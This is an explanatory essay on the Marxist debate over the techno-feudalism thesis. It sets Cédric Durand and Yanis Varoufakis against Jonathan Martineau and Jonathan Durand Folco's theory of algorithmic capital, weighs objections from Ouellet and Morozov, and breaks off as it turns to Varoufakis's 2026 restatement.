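# Jonathan Martineau and Jonathan Durand Folco against the techno-feudalism thesis

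## What does the techno-feudalism thesis claim?

The techno-feudalism thesis is the claim that the digital economy has brought back, or is moving toward, relations of dependence and tribute like those of feudalism. Its best-known defenders are the French economist Cédric Durand, whose *Techno-féodalisme* came out in 2020, and Yanis Varoufakis, a Greek economist and former finance minister. Jonathan Martineau and Jonathan Durand Folco, who teach in Montreal and Ottawa, answer that the power of the large technology firms is still capitalist and belongs to a new stage of capitalism, which they call algorithmic capital. (Durand and Durand Folco are two different people, on opposite sides.)

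All four write from the left, argue largely in Marx's terms, and accept that firms like Google and Amazon hold a great deal of power. They disagree about how such firms get their income. If Durand and Varoufakis are right, a critic who looks only at wages and the sale of goods will miss much of where that income comes from.

### Two ways of taking a surplus

A surplus is the part of what people produce that is left over after they have taken what they need to live on. Marxists distinguish kinds of society largely by who gets the surplus and how.

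A medieval peasant household with a plot, a plough and a few animals grew its own food and could get along without a lord. The lord could compel it to give him, say, three days a week of unpaid work on his fields or a third of its grain, with a manor court and armed men to enforce the demand. This is extra-economic coercion, the taking of a surplus by force, law or status rather than through the market. The lord didn't have to know anything about farming. Darcillon (2023) explains in *Digital Serfs*, a review of Durand's book, that taking the surplus under feudalism was separate from producing it.

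A factory worker is in a different position. She has no plot of land or machines, so she has to sell her working time to someone who has them. Suppose she adds 200 euros of value to the materials in a day and gets 120 in wages. The other 80 is surplus value, the value workers produce beyond their pay, and the employer keeps it without having to threaten her. Marxists call this exploitation even when the employer pays the going wage and honours the contract.

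Rent is income from owning or controlling access to something, rather than from producing goods or services. The owner of the only bridge across a river, for example, can keep charging a toll without producing anything. Capitalism has always included plenty of rent, such as the rent city landlords collect, so large rents at Google would not by themselves make Google feudal. The thesis also requires a dependence that people can't easily escape, and some evidence that collecting rent has displaced the pressure to produce more for less.

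Feudal economies lacked that pressure. Durand draws here on the historian Robert Brenner, who held that lords took so much from their peasants that the peasants could invest little in the land, and that the lords spent what they took on war and display. A mill owner who spent his profits that way would lose customers to one who bought better looms. Whether an economy grows therefore counts as evidence in this dispute.

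### Durand's argument

Durand begins with what he calls the "Silicon Valley consensus", the belief that small, inventive firms would bring growth back to the rich countries if governments kept markets flexible and property rights strong. Darcillon traces this belief to an unlikely alliance between veterans of the 1960s counter-culture, such as Stewart Brand, and free-market Republicans, and says the Clinton administration adopted it as a growth strategy in the 1990s. The economics came from Joseph Schumpeter's idea of "creative destruction", in which new firms drive out less efficient ones and the whole economy benefits.

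American Affairs' *Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism*, a review essay on Durand, Varoufakis and the political theorist Jodi Dean, goes through five paradoxes in Durand's account of how the outcome differed from what was expected. The start-ups grew into monopolies. Workers who expected autonomy got tighter control; *Coordonner pour dominer. À propos de Technoféodalisme, de Cédric Durand*, a review in Contretemps, quotes Durand's phrase about "neo-Stakhanovite" pressure in call centres and warehouses, a reference to the Soviet miner whose output the regime held up as an example to other workers. Innovation became concentrated in a few places, above all California. New technology arrived without much growth. The state, which was supposed to step back, had paid for much of the research.

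Durand's European example is the Lisbon strategy of 2000, through which the European Union aimed to become the world's most competitive economy by 2010. Europe's share of world output kept shrinking, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the share would have shrunk anyway as China grew. The general slowdown in growth and productivity is stronger evidence.

Durand (2020) next turns to dependence. His first example in *Technoféodalisme. Un extrait du livre de Cédric Durand* is Microsoft Word, which he uses partly because it does the job, but mostly because his editors, colleagues, students and university use it too, along with more than 1.2 billion other people. Good free alternatives exist, but users have no way to get everyone to switch at once, so they stay, and Microsoft collects tens of billions of dollars a year from its Office software.

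Google and Facebook have a stronger hold on their users because their services run on a feedback loop. People's searches, movements and ratings feed algorithms that provide something useful, such as the quickest route home, which attracts more people and generates more data. Each user also deposits contacts, habits, search history and passwords. Leaving means giving those up, and the firm has a strong incentive to keep it that way by limiting how well its service works with a competitor's. Durand compares the result to the glebe, the soil of the lord's estate, which a serf could not leave. He writes that "platforms are becoming fiefs," the territories that lords held and lived off.

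Durand extends the point to work. At the end of 2018 Uber had 3.9 million registered drivers, and it insisted that they were independent because they use their own cars, choose their hours and can switch to another app. It had a financial reason to insist, since treating them as employees would have raised its costs in the United States by about 20 to 30 percent. Durand lists the ways in which Uber still controls them, from opaque fares to the ban on taking a passenger's phone number. But his main point holds even if the drivers are independent. Uber's ratings, instant matching and ride histories give the service a quality that no driver can offer alone, so a driver who leaves can't take the business along, and Uber can profit from drivers' dependence on it.

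This is probably the best part of the analogy, because a serf also mostly worked without a foreman. However, American Affairs points out a flaw in it. A peasant outside the fief might still live off a hoe and some common land, but a driver outside Uber needs another way to earn money, like anyone who lives by wages.

Contretemps stresses that Durand considers platforms useful. On his account, Amazon helps people by connecting buyers with sellers they would never have heard of. He opposes breaking up the largest platforms because he thinks smaller ones would coordinate less well. But he objects that the owner's power comes from its position in the flow of information and bears little relation to what the service costs to provide.

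From there he gets to rent. The assets that matter most to these firms are intangible, meaning things like software, patents and databases, and Durand finds four kinds of rent in them:

- Intellectual property rent is the plainest. A drug company charges for the use of a formula it has patented.
- Natural monopoly rent arises where one big network serves people better than several small ones, and where a rival would have to sink huge sums before earning anything.
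- Dynamic innovation rent goes to a firm that controls an information system, gathers the data that other people's production throws off, and makes that data its own property.
- The "differential rent from intangibles" comes from the fact that a firm can copy an intangible asset for next to nothing.

Much of the argument depends on the differential rent. Suppose one company designs a shoe and another sews it. When orders double, the sewing company needs about twice as much leather and twice as many workers, while the designer just sends the same file again. Both companies' sales double, but only the sewing company's costs do, so the designer's share of the gains rises as the chain grows.

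If profit comes from owning bottlenecks, firms will invest in acquiring them. Durand concludes that investment now goes into the "forces of predation" instead of the forces of production, Marx's term for the tools, skills and labour with which a society makes things. In a passage that Darcillon quotes, Durand explains that the reference to feudalism is about the "rentier – i.e. non-productive – nature" of how value is captured. American Affairs objects that today's firms, unlike medieval lords, still reinvest profits in research and development, despite their share buybacks.

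Durand means the thesis less literally than his title suggests. He has in mind a mode of production, in Marx's sense of a whole way of organising work and taking the surplus, but he offers it as a hypothesis about where things are heading. He writes of feudal logics resurfacing in societies where market production is general. He grants that any likeness to medieval Europe or Japan is "remote and incomplete", above all because peasants produced separately and on a small scale, while production today is more collective than ever.

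Nor does he think that rent comes out of thin air. Against the theorist McKenzie Wark, who has suggested that something worse has already replaced capitalism, he holds that information is not going to become the main source of value. The exploitation of labour remains central to his picture of the world economy: workers produce a global mass of surplus value, and the owners of intangibles draw on it while doing comparatively little of the exploiting themselves. How the two halves fit together is not so clear. The reviewer in Contretemps notes that lords dominated peasants who worked, whereas platforms mostly dominate users, and thinks that Durand leaves the relation between exploitation and rent open. (Durand has since written another short book, *Beyond Techno-Feudalism*, which, according to Williams (2026), in *Book review*, grew out of lectures for a think tank, the La Boétie Institute.)

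### Varoufakis's stronger version

Varoufakis thinks techno-feudalism has already replaced capitalism. In a 2021 column for Project Syndicate, he argued that the economy now ran on digital platforms and central bank money instead of markets and private profit. He set out the theory in his 2023 book, *Technofeudalism: What Killed Capitalism*.

Its central notion is cloud capital. Varoufakis describes ordinary capital as something produced that helps to produce other things, like a loom, and that gives its owner power over people who own none and must work for wages. Cloud capital, the networked machines and software behind a service like Amazon's Alexa, is also a "produced means of behavioural modification and individuated command", as American Affairs quotes him, meaning a machine built to get particular people to do particular things. The reviewer is reminded of the 1950s alarm about advertising.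 Varoufakis anticipates this comparison and answers that people at least had a fighting chance against an advertising man but have none against Alexa.

For example, a firm that makes a phone app hires programmers, pays them wages and hopes for a profit, as capitalist firms have long done. But to reach customers it has to go through Apple's App Store, and Apple takes a commission, which Varoufakis calls cloud rent. He calls Apple's owners "cloudalists" and the app maker a vassal capitalist, who fears removal from the store so much that Apple doesn't need force to collect its rent. Wage workers driven by algorithms are cloud proles. Everyone who posts a video or a restaurant review is a cloud serf, who adds to the owner's capital without pay.

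In Varoufakis's account, profit still exists but is subordinate to rent, which app makers must pay out of what they earn. Buyers and sellers on Amazon lack the options they would have in a normal market, so he concludes that Amazon is a private estate, or "cloud fief", rather than a market. He traces the rise of the new class of owners to the large sums of money released in response to the crises of 2008 and 2020, and he doesn't expect them to lose power when cheap money ends.

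American Affairs replies that supermarkets have squeezed their suppliers for decades, and that French farmers were protesting about it in the 1960s, without anyone concluding that capitalism had ended. That seems fair for sellers. It is a weaker objection to the claim about users, because shoppers never did unpaid work to stock the supermarkets.

### Where the two part company

Versions of the thesis differ most obviously in how strong a claim they make. Evidence that factories still run on wage labour, and that firms still compete and invest, is a good argument against the claim that capitalism is dead. It is a weak objection to Cédric Durand, who says much of this himself.

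Varoufakis and Durand also disagree about markets. Varoufakis argues that the platform has replaced the market, while Durand, on the reading in Contretemps, argues that the platform makes the market possible, because strangers with poor information and no reason to trust each other would otherwise trade badly or not at all. Evidence that Amazon's sellers compete with one another would therefore count much more against Varoufakis's view than against Durand's.

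Varoufakis and Durand also differ on the role of unpaid users. Varoufakis's account depends on cloud serfs, whose free contributions replenish cloud capital. Durand attributes rents to scarcity and ownership, and Contretemps reads him as implicitly rejecting theories that trace platform profits to users' digital labour. An argument that posting a holiday photo isn't really work would therefore weaken Varoufakis's account but barely affect Durand's. Durand's account also depends less on whether algorithms can command people, because the rents he describes extend well beyond platforms, for example to drug patents.

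American Affairs argues that what both Durand and Varoufakis call rent is the higher-than-normal profit that capitalists have always made when competition is weak. In its view, this income has little in common with what a landowner gets from land.

### Martineau and Durand Folco

Jonathan Martineau and Jonathan Durand Folco, who wrote the reply, come from different disciplines. Martineau is an associate professor at the Liberal Arts College of Concordia University in Montreal, where he works on the history of ideas, political economy and technology. He wrote *Time, Capitalism and Alienation* and directs a research centre on time, technology and capitalism. Durand Folco is an associate professor at the School for Social Innovation of Saint Paul University in Ottawa, and a political philosopher who is particularly interested in democracy and cities. His earlier books include *À nous la ville!*,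 a treatise on municipalism.

Martineau and Durand Folco published *Le capital algorithmique. Accumulation, pouvoir et résistance à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle* with the Montreal publisher Écosociété in 2023. According to Marxist Sociology's *Understanding a new age of algorithmic capital* (2024), the book sums up a multidisciplinary research project on technology and capitalism over the previous two decades. Their article *The AI fix?* (November 2023) introduced English readers to this work, discussing algorithmic capital and social reproduction, the work of raising and caring for people.

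Verso published the English edition, translated by David Broder, in 2026 as *Algorithmic Capital: Resistance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. It has twenty theses instead of chapters. Booksellers disagree about the publication date. Massive Bookshop and several others give 22 September, the most likely date, while an early Swiss listing gave 23 June and a German one gives 13 October. By 1 December, Martineau and Durand Folco were extending the argument on Verso's site in *The Varieties of Algorithmic Capitalism*, which compares how state and capital combine in China and the United States.

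## Why do Martineau and Durand Folco say that algorithmic power is still capitalist?

Martineau and Durand Folco think the large technology firms are capitalist because they exploit labour on a huge scale and have to keep competing with one another. In their view, data is a new thing for the firms to accumulate, and the algorithm is a new tool for accumulating it.

*Le capital algorithmique* discusses Durand on pages 174 to 178. According to Ouellet's critical study of the book, *Misère de la théorie critique des algorithmes* (2024), those pages argue against the idea that platforms extract value as parasites, without going through production. Ouellet is a hostile reviewer and gives the passage only one sentence, so Martineau and Durand Folco's own articles and interviews are a better guide to their reasoning. The fullest statement in English is *The AI fix?*, which reuses material from the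 book and from another of their articles, *Vers une théorie globale du capitalisme algorithmique*. The book probably says little about Varoufakis, since Ouellet names only Durand as the target and Varoufakis's *Technofeudalism* came out in the same year.

### More than an economy

Much about a firm like Meta doesn't fit a definition of capitalism as wage labour plus markets. Its users supply content without pay. When Canada passed a law to move some platform revenue to the news media, Meta blocked news on its services there.

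Martineau and Durand Folco start from a wider definition of capitalism, taken from the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who calls it an "institutionalized social order". On her account, the economy of wages and sales depends on nature, political power and social reproduction, and it doesn't pay for most of what it takes from them. Fraser says that capitalist production "parasitizes" them. A car factory, for example, needs ore from the ground, courts to enforce its contracts, and people to raise and feed its workers.

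That word matters for the dispute with Durand. If capitalism has always relied partly on things it neither produced nor paid for, as the mill owners did, then a platform that does the same has not necessarily left capitalism. But the more kinds of taking this wide definition counts as normal for capitalism, the harder it is to say what would be evidence of another system.

Martineau and Durand Folco find one large gap in Fraser's theory: it leaves out technology. They point out that no kind of capitalism has worked without tools and transport. They fill the gap partly with an idea from Nick Dyer-Witheford and two co-authors, the "general conditions of production", meaning technologies such as railways and electricity that gradually become necessary to every industry. Algorithms and AI are now joining these technologies. Martineau and Durand Folco therefore distinguish "algorithmic capitalism",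 the whole society, from "algorithmic capital", the way of accumulating that now dominates it.

### What changed after 2008

Martineau and Durand Folco begin their account with the recession of 2007–09, which hit an already worn-out model of growth based on finance and global trade. Some investment then moved from financial products into technology. Central banks encouraged this shift through quantitative easing, large bond purchases that lowered returns on other investments and led investors to look for higher ones. The big technology firms also had large cash reserves to spend. Cloud computing, smartphones and advances in machine learning had arrived at about the same time, which gave them new things to invest in.

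Martineau and Durand Folco call the recovery of the 2010s a "technological fix". It restored profits and came with promises that apps would solve social problems, for example by providing gig work to people who had lost their jobs.

In *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis*, Varoufakis (2026) also bases his thesis on how capital accumulates, and he too gives central bank money a leading role. His disagreement with Martineau and Durand Folco is about what the firms built with that money, so the history of the crisis isn't enough to settle it.

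Martineau told Berthier (2024), in *Des logiques algorithmiques au service du capital et contre la démocratie*, that every form of capitalism combines exploitation with extraction, and that the way the two now fit together is new. Data extraction contributes directly to the accumulation of capital. Google pioneered this business model in the early 2000s, and it has since spread to farming, finance, manufacturing and retail. In the same interview, Durand Folco said that firms turn personal data into income and also use it to train AI. He prefers the word "algorithmic" to "platform" or "data" because of this second use.

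Meal delivery shows how exploitation and data collection are connected. The firm pays a courier less than the value his work adds, which is ordinary exploitation. As he works, his phone also records every route and delay, and the firm can use those records to schedule other couriers more tightly and get more work out of them.

### Competing over algorithms

Martineau and Durand Folco argue that algorithms and data are now among the main things firms compete over. This matters for the feudal comparison because lords could keep collecting from their peasants without improving anything. One of their examples is voice assistants, which Amazon, Google, Apple and Tencent all want to put in people's homes, partly because casual talk around the kitchen table is excellent material for training speech recognition. By 2023 Amazon had sold more than 500 million Alexa devices.

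Competition to capture data isn't conclusive evidence that algorithmic power is capitalist. Lords also competed for land, and Cédric Durand could answer that a race for data is a race for territory. The role of algorithms in production is better evidence, because lords didn't have to manage production and could leave the farming to their peasants.

Martineau and Durand Folco say that algorithms now assign digital labour and increasingly determine how people work. Algorithms also help to make goods. General Electric's Predix and Siemens's MindSphere, for instance, are platforms that rent or sell manufacturers the software to automate a plant. A manufacturer who pays for this software wants more output from less labour, which is what Marx expected competition to make employers seek. Even if the software's owner collects something like rent, the customer is still under capitalist pressure to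 raise productivity.

Advertising is a harder case. Martineau and Durand Folco treat predictions of what people will do as a product that Google and Facebook sell to advertisers. Ouellet denies that such predictions are what makes contemporary capitalism distinctive. But if Martineau and Durand Folco are right, these firms make and sell a product as well as charging for access to an audience.

### A new stage, and a metaphor

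Martineau and Durand Folco argue that all this adds up to a new stage of capitalism. They take their definition of a stage from regulation theory, a French school of economics that studies how capitalism stays stable for a few decades at a time despite its conflicts. In this theory, a stage combines a regime of accumulation with a "mode of regulation". A regime of accumulation is a lasting pattern in how capital is invested, makes profit and grows. It needs a mode of regulation, which is the set of rules and habits that keep millions of separate decisions compatible with the pattern. Their example of such a combination is Fordism, the system of mass production.

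They say the mode of regulation in the present stage is "algorithmic governmentality", which means steering people's behaviour through data and automated decisions. Martineau gives the example of car insurers that are testing sensors in their customers' vehicles. Drivers who keep to the speed limit pay less, and running a red light could raise a driver's premium immediately.

Martineau stresses that this kind of power works through incentives and doesn't need police or threats. If so, it differs from the extra-economic coercion of a manor court. But he also mentions that the insurer could stop the car from starting if the customer hasn't paid, which looks much more like force.

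In a 2024 summary of the book, Durand Folco and Martineau describe the austerity decade after 2008 as a transition, with breaks and continuities, to a stage that builds on neoliberal capitalism and then supersedes it. They write that "technofeudal" and "neofeudal" accounts help readers grasp parts of the new reality but are "best read as metaphors". A metaphor can be apt, but it cannot replace a theory of where the income comes from.

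Durand Folco uses the feudal metaphor himself. In May 2025 the residents of Boca Chica, a Texas village of about 300 people, most of them employees of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, voted to incorporate it as a town called Starbase. *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme* (Durand Folco, 2026) calls the town a "fief" controlled by Musk and SpaceX's managers. The same article still describes the economy as a new regime of accumulation that exploits click workers, who do small online tasks for pay, so Durand Folco evidently sees no contradiction in calling a town a fief and the firm that runs it capitalist.

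### The missing workers

Martineau and Durand Folco object most directly to the rent theorists in *Les quatre moments du travail algorithmique*, a 2023 article in *Anthropologie et Sociétés*. They say that a growing literature, including work by Durand, Varoufakis and Jodi Dean, explains the power of the web giants by rent and tends to play down production, labour and exploitation. They leave a full critique to other work and point to Evgeny Morozov for a similar position.

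They are much harder on Shoshana Zuboff, whose book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* attributes technology firms' profits to the taking of users' data. *The AI fix?* objects that her theory has capitalists "but strangely enough, no workers". The milder wording about rent theories is fair, at least to Durand, who holds that workers somewhere produce the surplus value on which technology firms draw. The objection to him has to be about where workers are exploited. Durand mostly finds the exploitation in other firms, while Martineau and Durand Folco find it all along the chain that builds and runs the algorithms.

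They call the work along this chain algorithmic labour and divide it into four "moments", meaning parts of one process.

- **Digital labour** includes the click worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who labels videos or matches products in a catalogue, often to train software or to do what it can't. Half of these workers earn less than two dollars an hour, according to a 2019 figure that the pair take from the sociologist Antonio Casilli. Jeff Bezos called the service "artificial artificial intelligence".
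- **Extractive labour** includes the miner in Kivu, in the eastern Congo, who digs for coltan. Manufacturers need the tantalum in it for the capacitors in almost every digital device. Some miners work for themselves, and some work at gunpoint for armed groups. Many can't tell coltan from cheaper ores or follow its price, so the middlemen have the advantage.
- **Industrial labour** includes the assembler at Foxconn's complex in Shenzhen, which makes iPhones. Accounts from the early 2010s describe more than 430,000 employees there, with 12-hour shifts, weeks that regularly reached 72 hours, and company dormitories.
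- **Domestic labour** includes the person who runs a household with a Samsung smart fridge. The fridge shows whether there is any milk left and can order more, and it also collects data on what the family eats and when. Setting it up and managing it becomes a chore of its own.

Martineau and Durand Folco also count the platforms' own engineers and data scientists as digital labour. These workers are very well paid, and their jobs are closer to traditional wage work.

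All this counts against the picture of an idle rent collector. An algorithmic service stops working unless people keep mining, assembling, labelling and correcting, whereas a bridge owner could do nothing for a year and still collect tolls. Martineau and Durand Folco think users easily miss this labour. They call the mistake the fetishism of the algorithm, after Marx's argument that people credit goods with powers that really belong to the labour behind them. When somebody asks Alexa for dish soap and it arrives, the voice seems to have fetched it, and the warehouse staff and the driver go unnoticed. Anyone who describes Amazon as just owning an algorithm and charging for its use could make the same mistake.

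The four cases aren't equally good evidence, though. The click worker is probably the best evidence, since she works on the algorithm itself and the platform profits from her work. The Foxconn assembler is plainly an exploited wage worker, but she works for Foxconn, not Apple. Durand can easily fit that into his theory, with Apple as the shoe designer and Foxconn as the sewing company.

The miner working at gunpoint is odd support for the claim that algorithmic power is still capitalist, because he is clearly subject to extra-economic coercion. To count his work as part of capitalism, Martineau and Durand Folco need Fraser's broad definition, on which capitalism has always taken things by force as well as paying wages.

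The household is the most difficult case, because surplus value is measured against a wage and nobody pays the fridge's owner to generate data. In the related case of people who post and rate things online, Martineau and Durand Folco say that the activity produces economic value and that it "can be useful" to regard it as work. They have reason to be cautious, because *The AI fix?* also says that data extraction disrupts the link between labour time and exchange value that has held since capitalism began. If that link has weakened, it is hard to say how much surplus value a firm takes from an evening of scrolling, or even what unit to measure it in.

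### What they concede about rent

Martineau and Durand Folco accept that platforms collect rent. In their 2023 article, they call rent a very important aspect of the platform economy in the same sentence where they criticise the rent theorists. They say that companies like Uber, Airbnb and Deliveroo can draw rent merely by owning the algorithm and the interface through which other people trade. They also accept that algorithms can yield differential rent, a category that is also important in Durand's book. In their 2024 summary, they list Durand among the writers on the political economy of platforms whose work they build on.

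The remaining disagreement is about whether rent or the reorganisation of labour is the more basic explanation. Durand argues that these firms can take so much of the surplus that workers produce elsewhere because they own scarce intangible assets. Martineau and Durand Folco treat rent as one of several ways in which algorithmic capital makes money, all of which depend on labour that it has reorganised.

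### A 20-dollar ride

Suppose a passenger pays 20 dollars for a ride. The app keeps 5 dollars as commission and the driver gets 15, of which 6 covers fuel and wear on her car.

On the first reading, the driver runs a tiny transport business and produces the whole ride herself. The app controls her access to passengers, and the 5 dollars are a toll for that access. The fewer other ways she has to reach passengers, the higher the toll. If a free service found her just as many passengers, she would keep the 5 dollars and the ride would be the same.

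On the second reading, she is in effect a worker. Of the 20 dollars, 6 only replace the fuel and wear, so her labour has added 14. She keeps 9 and the app takes a commission of 5, about 36 percent of what she added (ignoring the app's own costs). The calculation is the same as for the factory worker who adds 200 euros and gets 120, and on this reading the commission is surplus value.

The dollars are the same under both readings, so which one is right depends on what the app does to get its 5 dollars. Suppose better matching takes the driver from two rides an hour to three. The app's hourly income from her rises from 10 dollars to 15. A bridge owner would also like more carts to cross, but unlike a platform, he can't tell the carters where to go next. Martineau and Durand Folco cite research by Niels van Doorn, who found that platforms exert extreme control over people they call independent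 contractors and tend to keep a surplus of workers available.

This favours the second reading but doesn't rule out the first. Martineau and Durand Folco themselves call Uber's income rent when it comes simply from owning the interface, and their articles don't explain how to divide the 5 dollars between rent and surplus value.

Besides the 20 dollars, each ride produces a record of the route, the price the passenger accepted, and the ratings the driver and passenger gave each other. The app's owner can sell that record, use it to attract investors, or train the matching system on it. The owner might therefore have a reason to arrange the ride even without taking a commission.

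## How well does their case stand up to its critics?

Maxime Ouellet, who teaches at the media school of the Université du Québec à Montréal, agrees with Martineau and Durand Folco that the economy is still capitalist but thinks they misdescribe how technology firms make money. Cédric Durand and Varoufakis think that calling these firms capitalist in the usual way misses what is new about them. Martineau and Durand Folco's claim that algorithmic power is capitalist holds up fairly well against these objections, but their claims that unpaid users produce value and that capitalism has entered a new stage hold up less well.

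### Does a Facebook post produce value?

Ouellet objects that Martineau and Durand Folco confuse creating value with appropriating it. Suppose a subcontractor's workers create a surplus of 100 dollars on a batch of phones, and a patent owner charges the subcontractor 60 dollars to use the patent. The patent owner now has 60 dollars of the surplus, but the total is still 100. Ouellet, following the economist Duncan Foley, thinks the information economy works mostly this way.

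On this view, only wage labour generates surplus value, so people who write Facebook posts or put erotic pictures on OnlyFans don't generate any. Ouellet adds that a commodity's value depends on the labour time needed to reproduce it, which for information is close to zero. The big technology firms instead have intangible assets, which he says make up 95 percent of the value of the five largest listed companies. These assets let the firms restrict access to knowledge that society produced in common and claim income from it, while badly exploited workers at subcontractors make the goods.

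Ouellet rejects the feudal label partly because technology firms have to keep turning data and knowledge into innovations to hold off competitors. But his account of where the firms' money comes from is very close to Durand's and further from that of Martineau and Durand Folco.

Martineau and Durand Folco don't appear to have published a reply to Ouellet. The best available answer is in their earlier article, *Les quatre moments du travail à l'ère du capital algorithmique* (2023). It follows Casilli in holding that a platform gains from posts and ratings much as a ride app gains from its ride records. A restaurant rating also helps the platform sort and evaluate content, and a photo of a face on Instagram can help train facial recognition software. Martineau and Durand Folco add that some users have demanded pay, including contributors to the Huffington Post and the community leaders who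 brought a class action against AOL.

These examples show that the activity is useful to platforms, but Ouellet asks for more than that. Wild bees are useful to an orchard owner, who would have to pay for pollination without them, but no Marxist would say that the owner takes surplus value from the bees. Martineau and Durand Folco could reply that users, unlike bees, often do what a firm would otherwise pay a person to do. That reply is good when the user moderates a forum or labels pictures, but poor when the user posts a holiday photo.

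The charge of confusion is partly unfair. Martineau and Durand Folco write that a platform leaves the production of value to an "ecosystem" and then tries to capture it, so they know that producing value differs from capturing it. But they give no argument that unpaid users create value in Marx's sense. They could give up Marx's sense of value, since they already think data extraction has upset the old link between labour time and value. But then they couldn't say that platforms exploit these users in the strict Marxist sense.

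Ouellet's argument also has a weakness, because zero reproduction time describes a patent much better than a working service. Copying a file costs almost nothing, but answering a search query or running a chatbot uses servers and electricity every time. Durand (2022), in *Scouting capital's frontiers*, points out that cloud computing needs vast data farms and a million kilometres of cable.

The objection to counting users' posts as labour doesn't apply to click workers, phone assemblers or delivery drivers, who all work for pay. Martineau and Durand Folco can concede that posting a holiday photo isn't labour and still keep most of their case for calling the system capitalist.

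### A new stage, or more of the same?

Ouellet also denies that algorithms have brought a new regime of accumulation. He cites a 2019 article by Mathieu Montalban and two co-authors, who work in regulation theory, the school from which Martineau and Durand Folco take their idea of a stage. Montalban and his co-authors conclude that platforms developed inside the finance-led regime, depend on its monetary and financial arrangements, leave the ranking of its institutions largely unchanged, and accelerate trends that had already begun.

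Ouellet supports this with history. In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act allowed publicly funded research to become private patents. Looser rules let pension funds invest in firms that had intangible assets but no income, which fed the bubble that burst in 2000. After 2008, data became the new asset for investors to value. Ouellet thinks talk of an AI revolution has a similar financial purpose, because it keeps up investors' hopes of future income. He also quotes a line from the Wall Street Journal describing Apple as a hedge fund that sells phones.

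He makes a similar argument about algorithmic governmentality, which Martineau and Durand Folco regard as the successor to neoliberal regulation. The economist Friedrich Hayek had already described the market as a device for transmitting information, and Frank Rosenblatt, who developed an early neural network in the 1950s, drew on Hayek. This is interesting intellectual history but weak evidence about the economy, because a technology can draw on neoliberal ideas and still change how firms make money.

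Martineau and Durand Folco never say that finance went away, and they write that the crash "did not put an end to financialization". But in the same article they say that an algorithmic logic is "gradually replacing" the financial one, so Ouellet isn't attacking a straw man.

They could also point out that Montalban's article came out before the boom in generative AI. But for that reply to work, they would need to show changes in the institutions that regulation theorists look at: wage relations, money and finance, innovation, the state and international relations. Martineau and Durand Folco list many kinds of algorithmic regulation, including nudges, recommendations and automated penalties. The list shows that these techniques have spread, but not that they now matter more than interest rates or shareholders' demands in deciding where investment goes.

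Ouellet has the stronger argument for now. If Ouellet is right, Martineau and Durand Folco would have to give up their claim that capitalism has entered a new stage, but this wouldn't support the techno-feudalism thesis, because a later phase of finance-led capitalism is still capitalism.

### Durand's dispute with Morozov

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov, whose position Martineau and Durand Folco have called similar to theirs, attacked the feudal theories in *New Left Review* in 2022. He contrasted two definitions of capitalism. Brenner defines it as a system in which competition forces owners to innovate and people without property have to look for paid work. The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein defines it as a world system that has always moved wealth from poor regions to rich ones, partly by force.

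Morozov prefers Wallerstein's definition of capitalism, under which coercion by platforms doesn't justify declaring a new system. He also asks why Alphabet and Amazon would spend tens of billions of dollars on research and development if they were lazy rentiers.

Durand answers by separating how people work from how others take a share of what they produce. The medieval historian Guy Bois defined feudalism as small individual production plus a lord's levy backed by political force. Durand grants, as he did in his book, that the first half of this definition doesn't fit the digital economy. He thinks the second half does. Google draws income from its control over access, and he compares that income to a road toll.

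He accepts that these firms have to invest, since they can lose their position, as MySpace did to Facebook. But he thinks they invest to gain control. A firm with enough data centres, data and software becomes very hard for a smaller one to challenge.

Cédric Durand's evidence is suggestive. Investment has fallen as a share of output in the rich countries over the past half-century. In the United States, profits at the 90th percentile rose from 2.1 times the median in the 1970s to more than six times by 2017. But he also reports that this divergence disappears once total assets, including financial and intangible ones, are included in the calculation. He takes the large holdings of cash and intangibles as a sign that firms lack productive investments and grow by buying other firms. He admits that the statistics for a rigorous test don't exist yet.

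The dispute resumed in August 2025, when Morozov published another critique in *Le Monde diplomatique*. He pointed out that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to put about 320 billion dollars into AI infrastructure that year and were fighting a price war over AI services. He also compared cloud computing to the industrial equipment that Siemens sells, since other firms buy both because they need them for production.

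Durand replied in Contretemps with *Où le numérique nous emmène-t-il ?*, which Verso published in English as *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (2025). He says Morozov looks only at technology firms and misses their effect on everyone else. Net private investment, which is investment minus wear and tear, collapsed in the euro area, Britain and the United States after 2008 and hadn't recovered by 2024. Productivity growth has been slowing since the mid-1990s.

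Durand thinks the technology firms contribute to this stagnation, because the "digital tribute" they collect makes investment less profitable in other industries. He doesn't accept heavy spending as proof of capitalism, since feudal lords also competed through spending on fortifications and lavish parties. He also argues, drawing on Marx and the economist Ernest Mandel, that competition itself tends to end in monopoly.

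### What 320 billion dollars can show

Such spending shows that firms expect a return and fear falling behind, but not whether the return will be ordinary profit or rent. A firm that collects rent might also spend to keep competitors out, as the owner of a toll bridge might pay for a second bridge just to keep a competitor off the river.

The spending does show that technology firms can't collect money without doing much. But neither Cédric Durand nor Varoufakis thinks they can. Varoufakis wrote in 2026 of "multi-trillion-dollar investments" by firms as ruthless as Ford once was.

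A price war is better evidence of capitalist competition, because customers get more for their money. But Amazon and Uber took years to make a profit while they built their market positions, so low prices today could lead to high fees later. It would be more useful to know what happens to prices after weaker firms drop out, and how easily customers can switch suppliers.

Durand's figures have problems too. His investment series ends in 2024, so it can't show the effect of the spending that Morozov cites. Data centres count as private investment, so building one raises the total unless it displaces at least as much investment elsewhere. Durand asserts that it does but doesn't demonstrate it. Productivity growth also began to slow before Google existed, so Google can't have started the slowdown.

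Durand acknowledges that inequality, finance, international competition and government policy also matter. The slowdown is good evidence against the view that competition in technology is making the whole economy thrive, but much weaker evidence that technology firms live on tribute.

Martineau and Durand Folco don't need a thriving economy to call it capitalist, since capitalism has had many long slumps. But by their definition, the new stage they propose requires a "general and relatively coherent progression of capital accumulation", and they describe the technology sector as a new engine of growth. If net investment stayed low for sixteen years after 2008, the progression wasn't very general. Durand made this point about investment against Morozov, but it may be a stronger objection to Martineau and Durand Folco, especially combined with Ouellet's doubts.

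### Varoufakis's restatement for Marxists

In August 2026, Varoufakis answered his Marxist critics in *Technofeudalism and the Future of Capitalism*, an essay for the newsletter Savage Minds. He also published a differently worded version in Jacobin.

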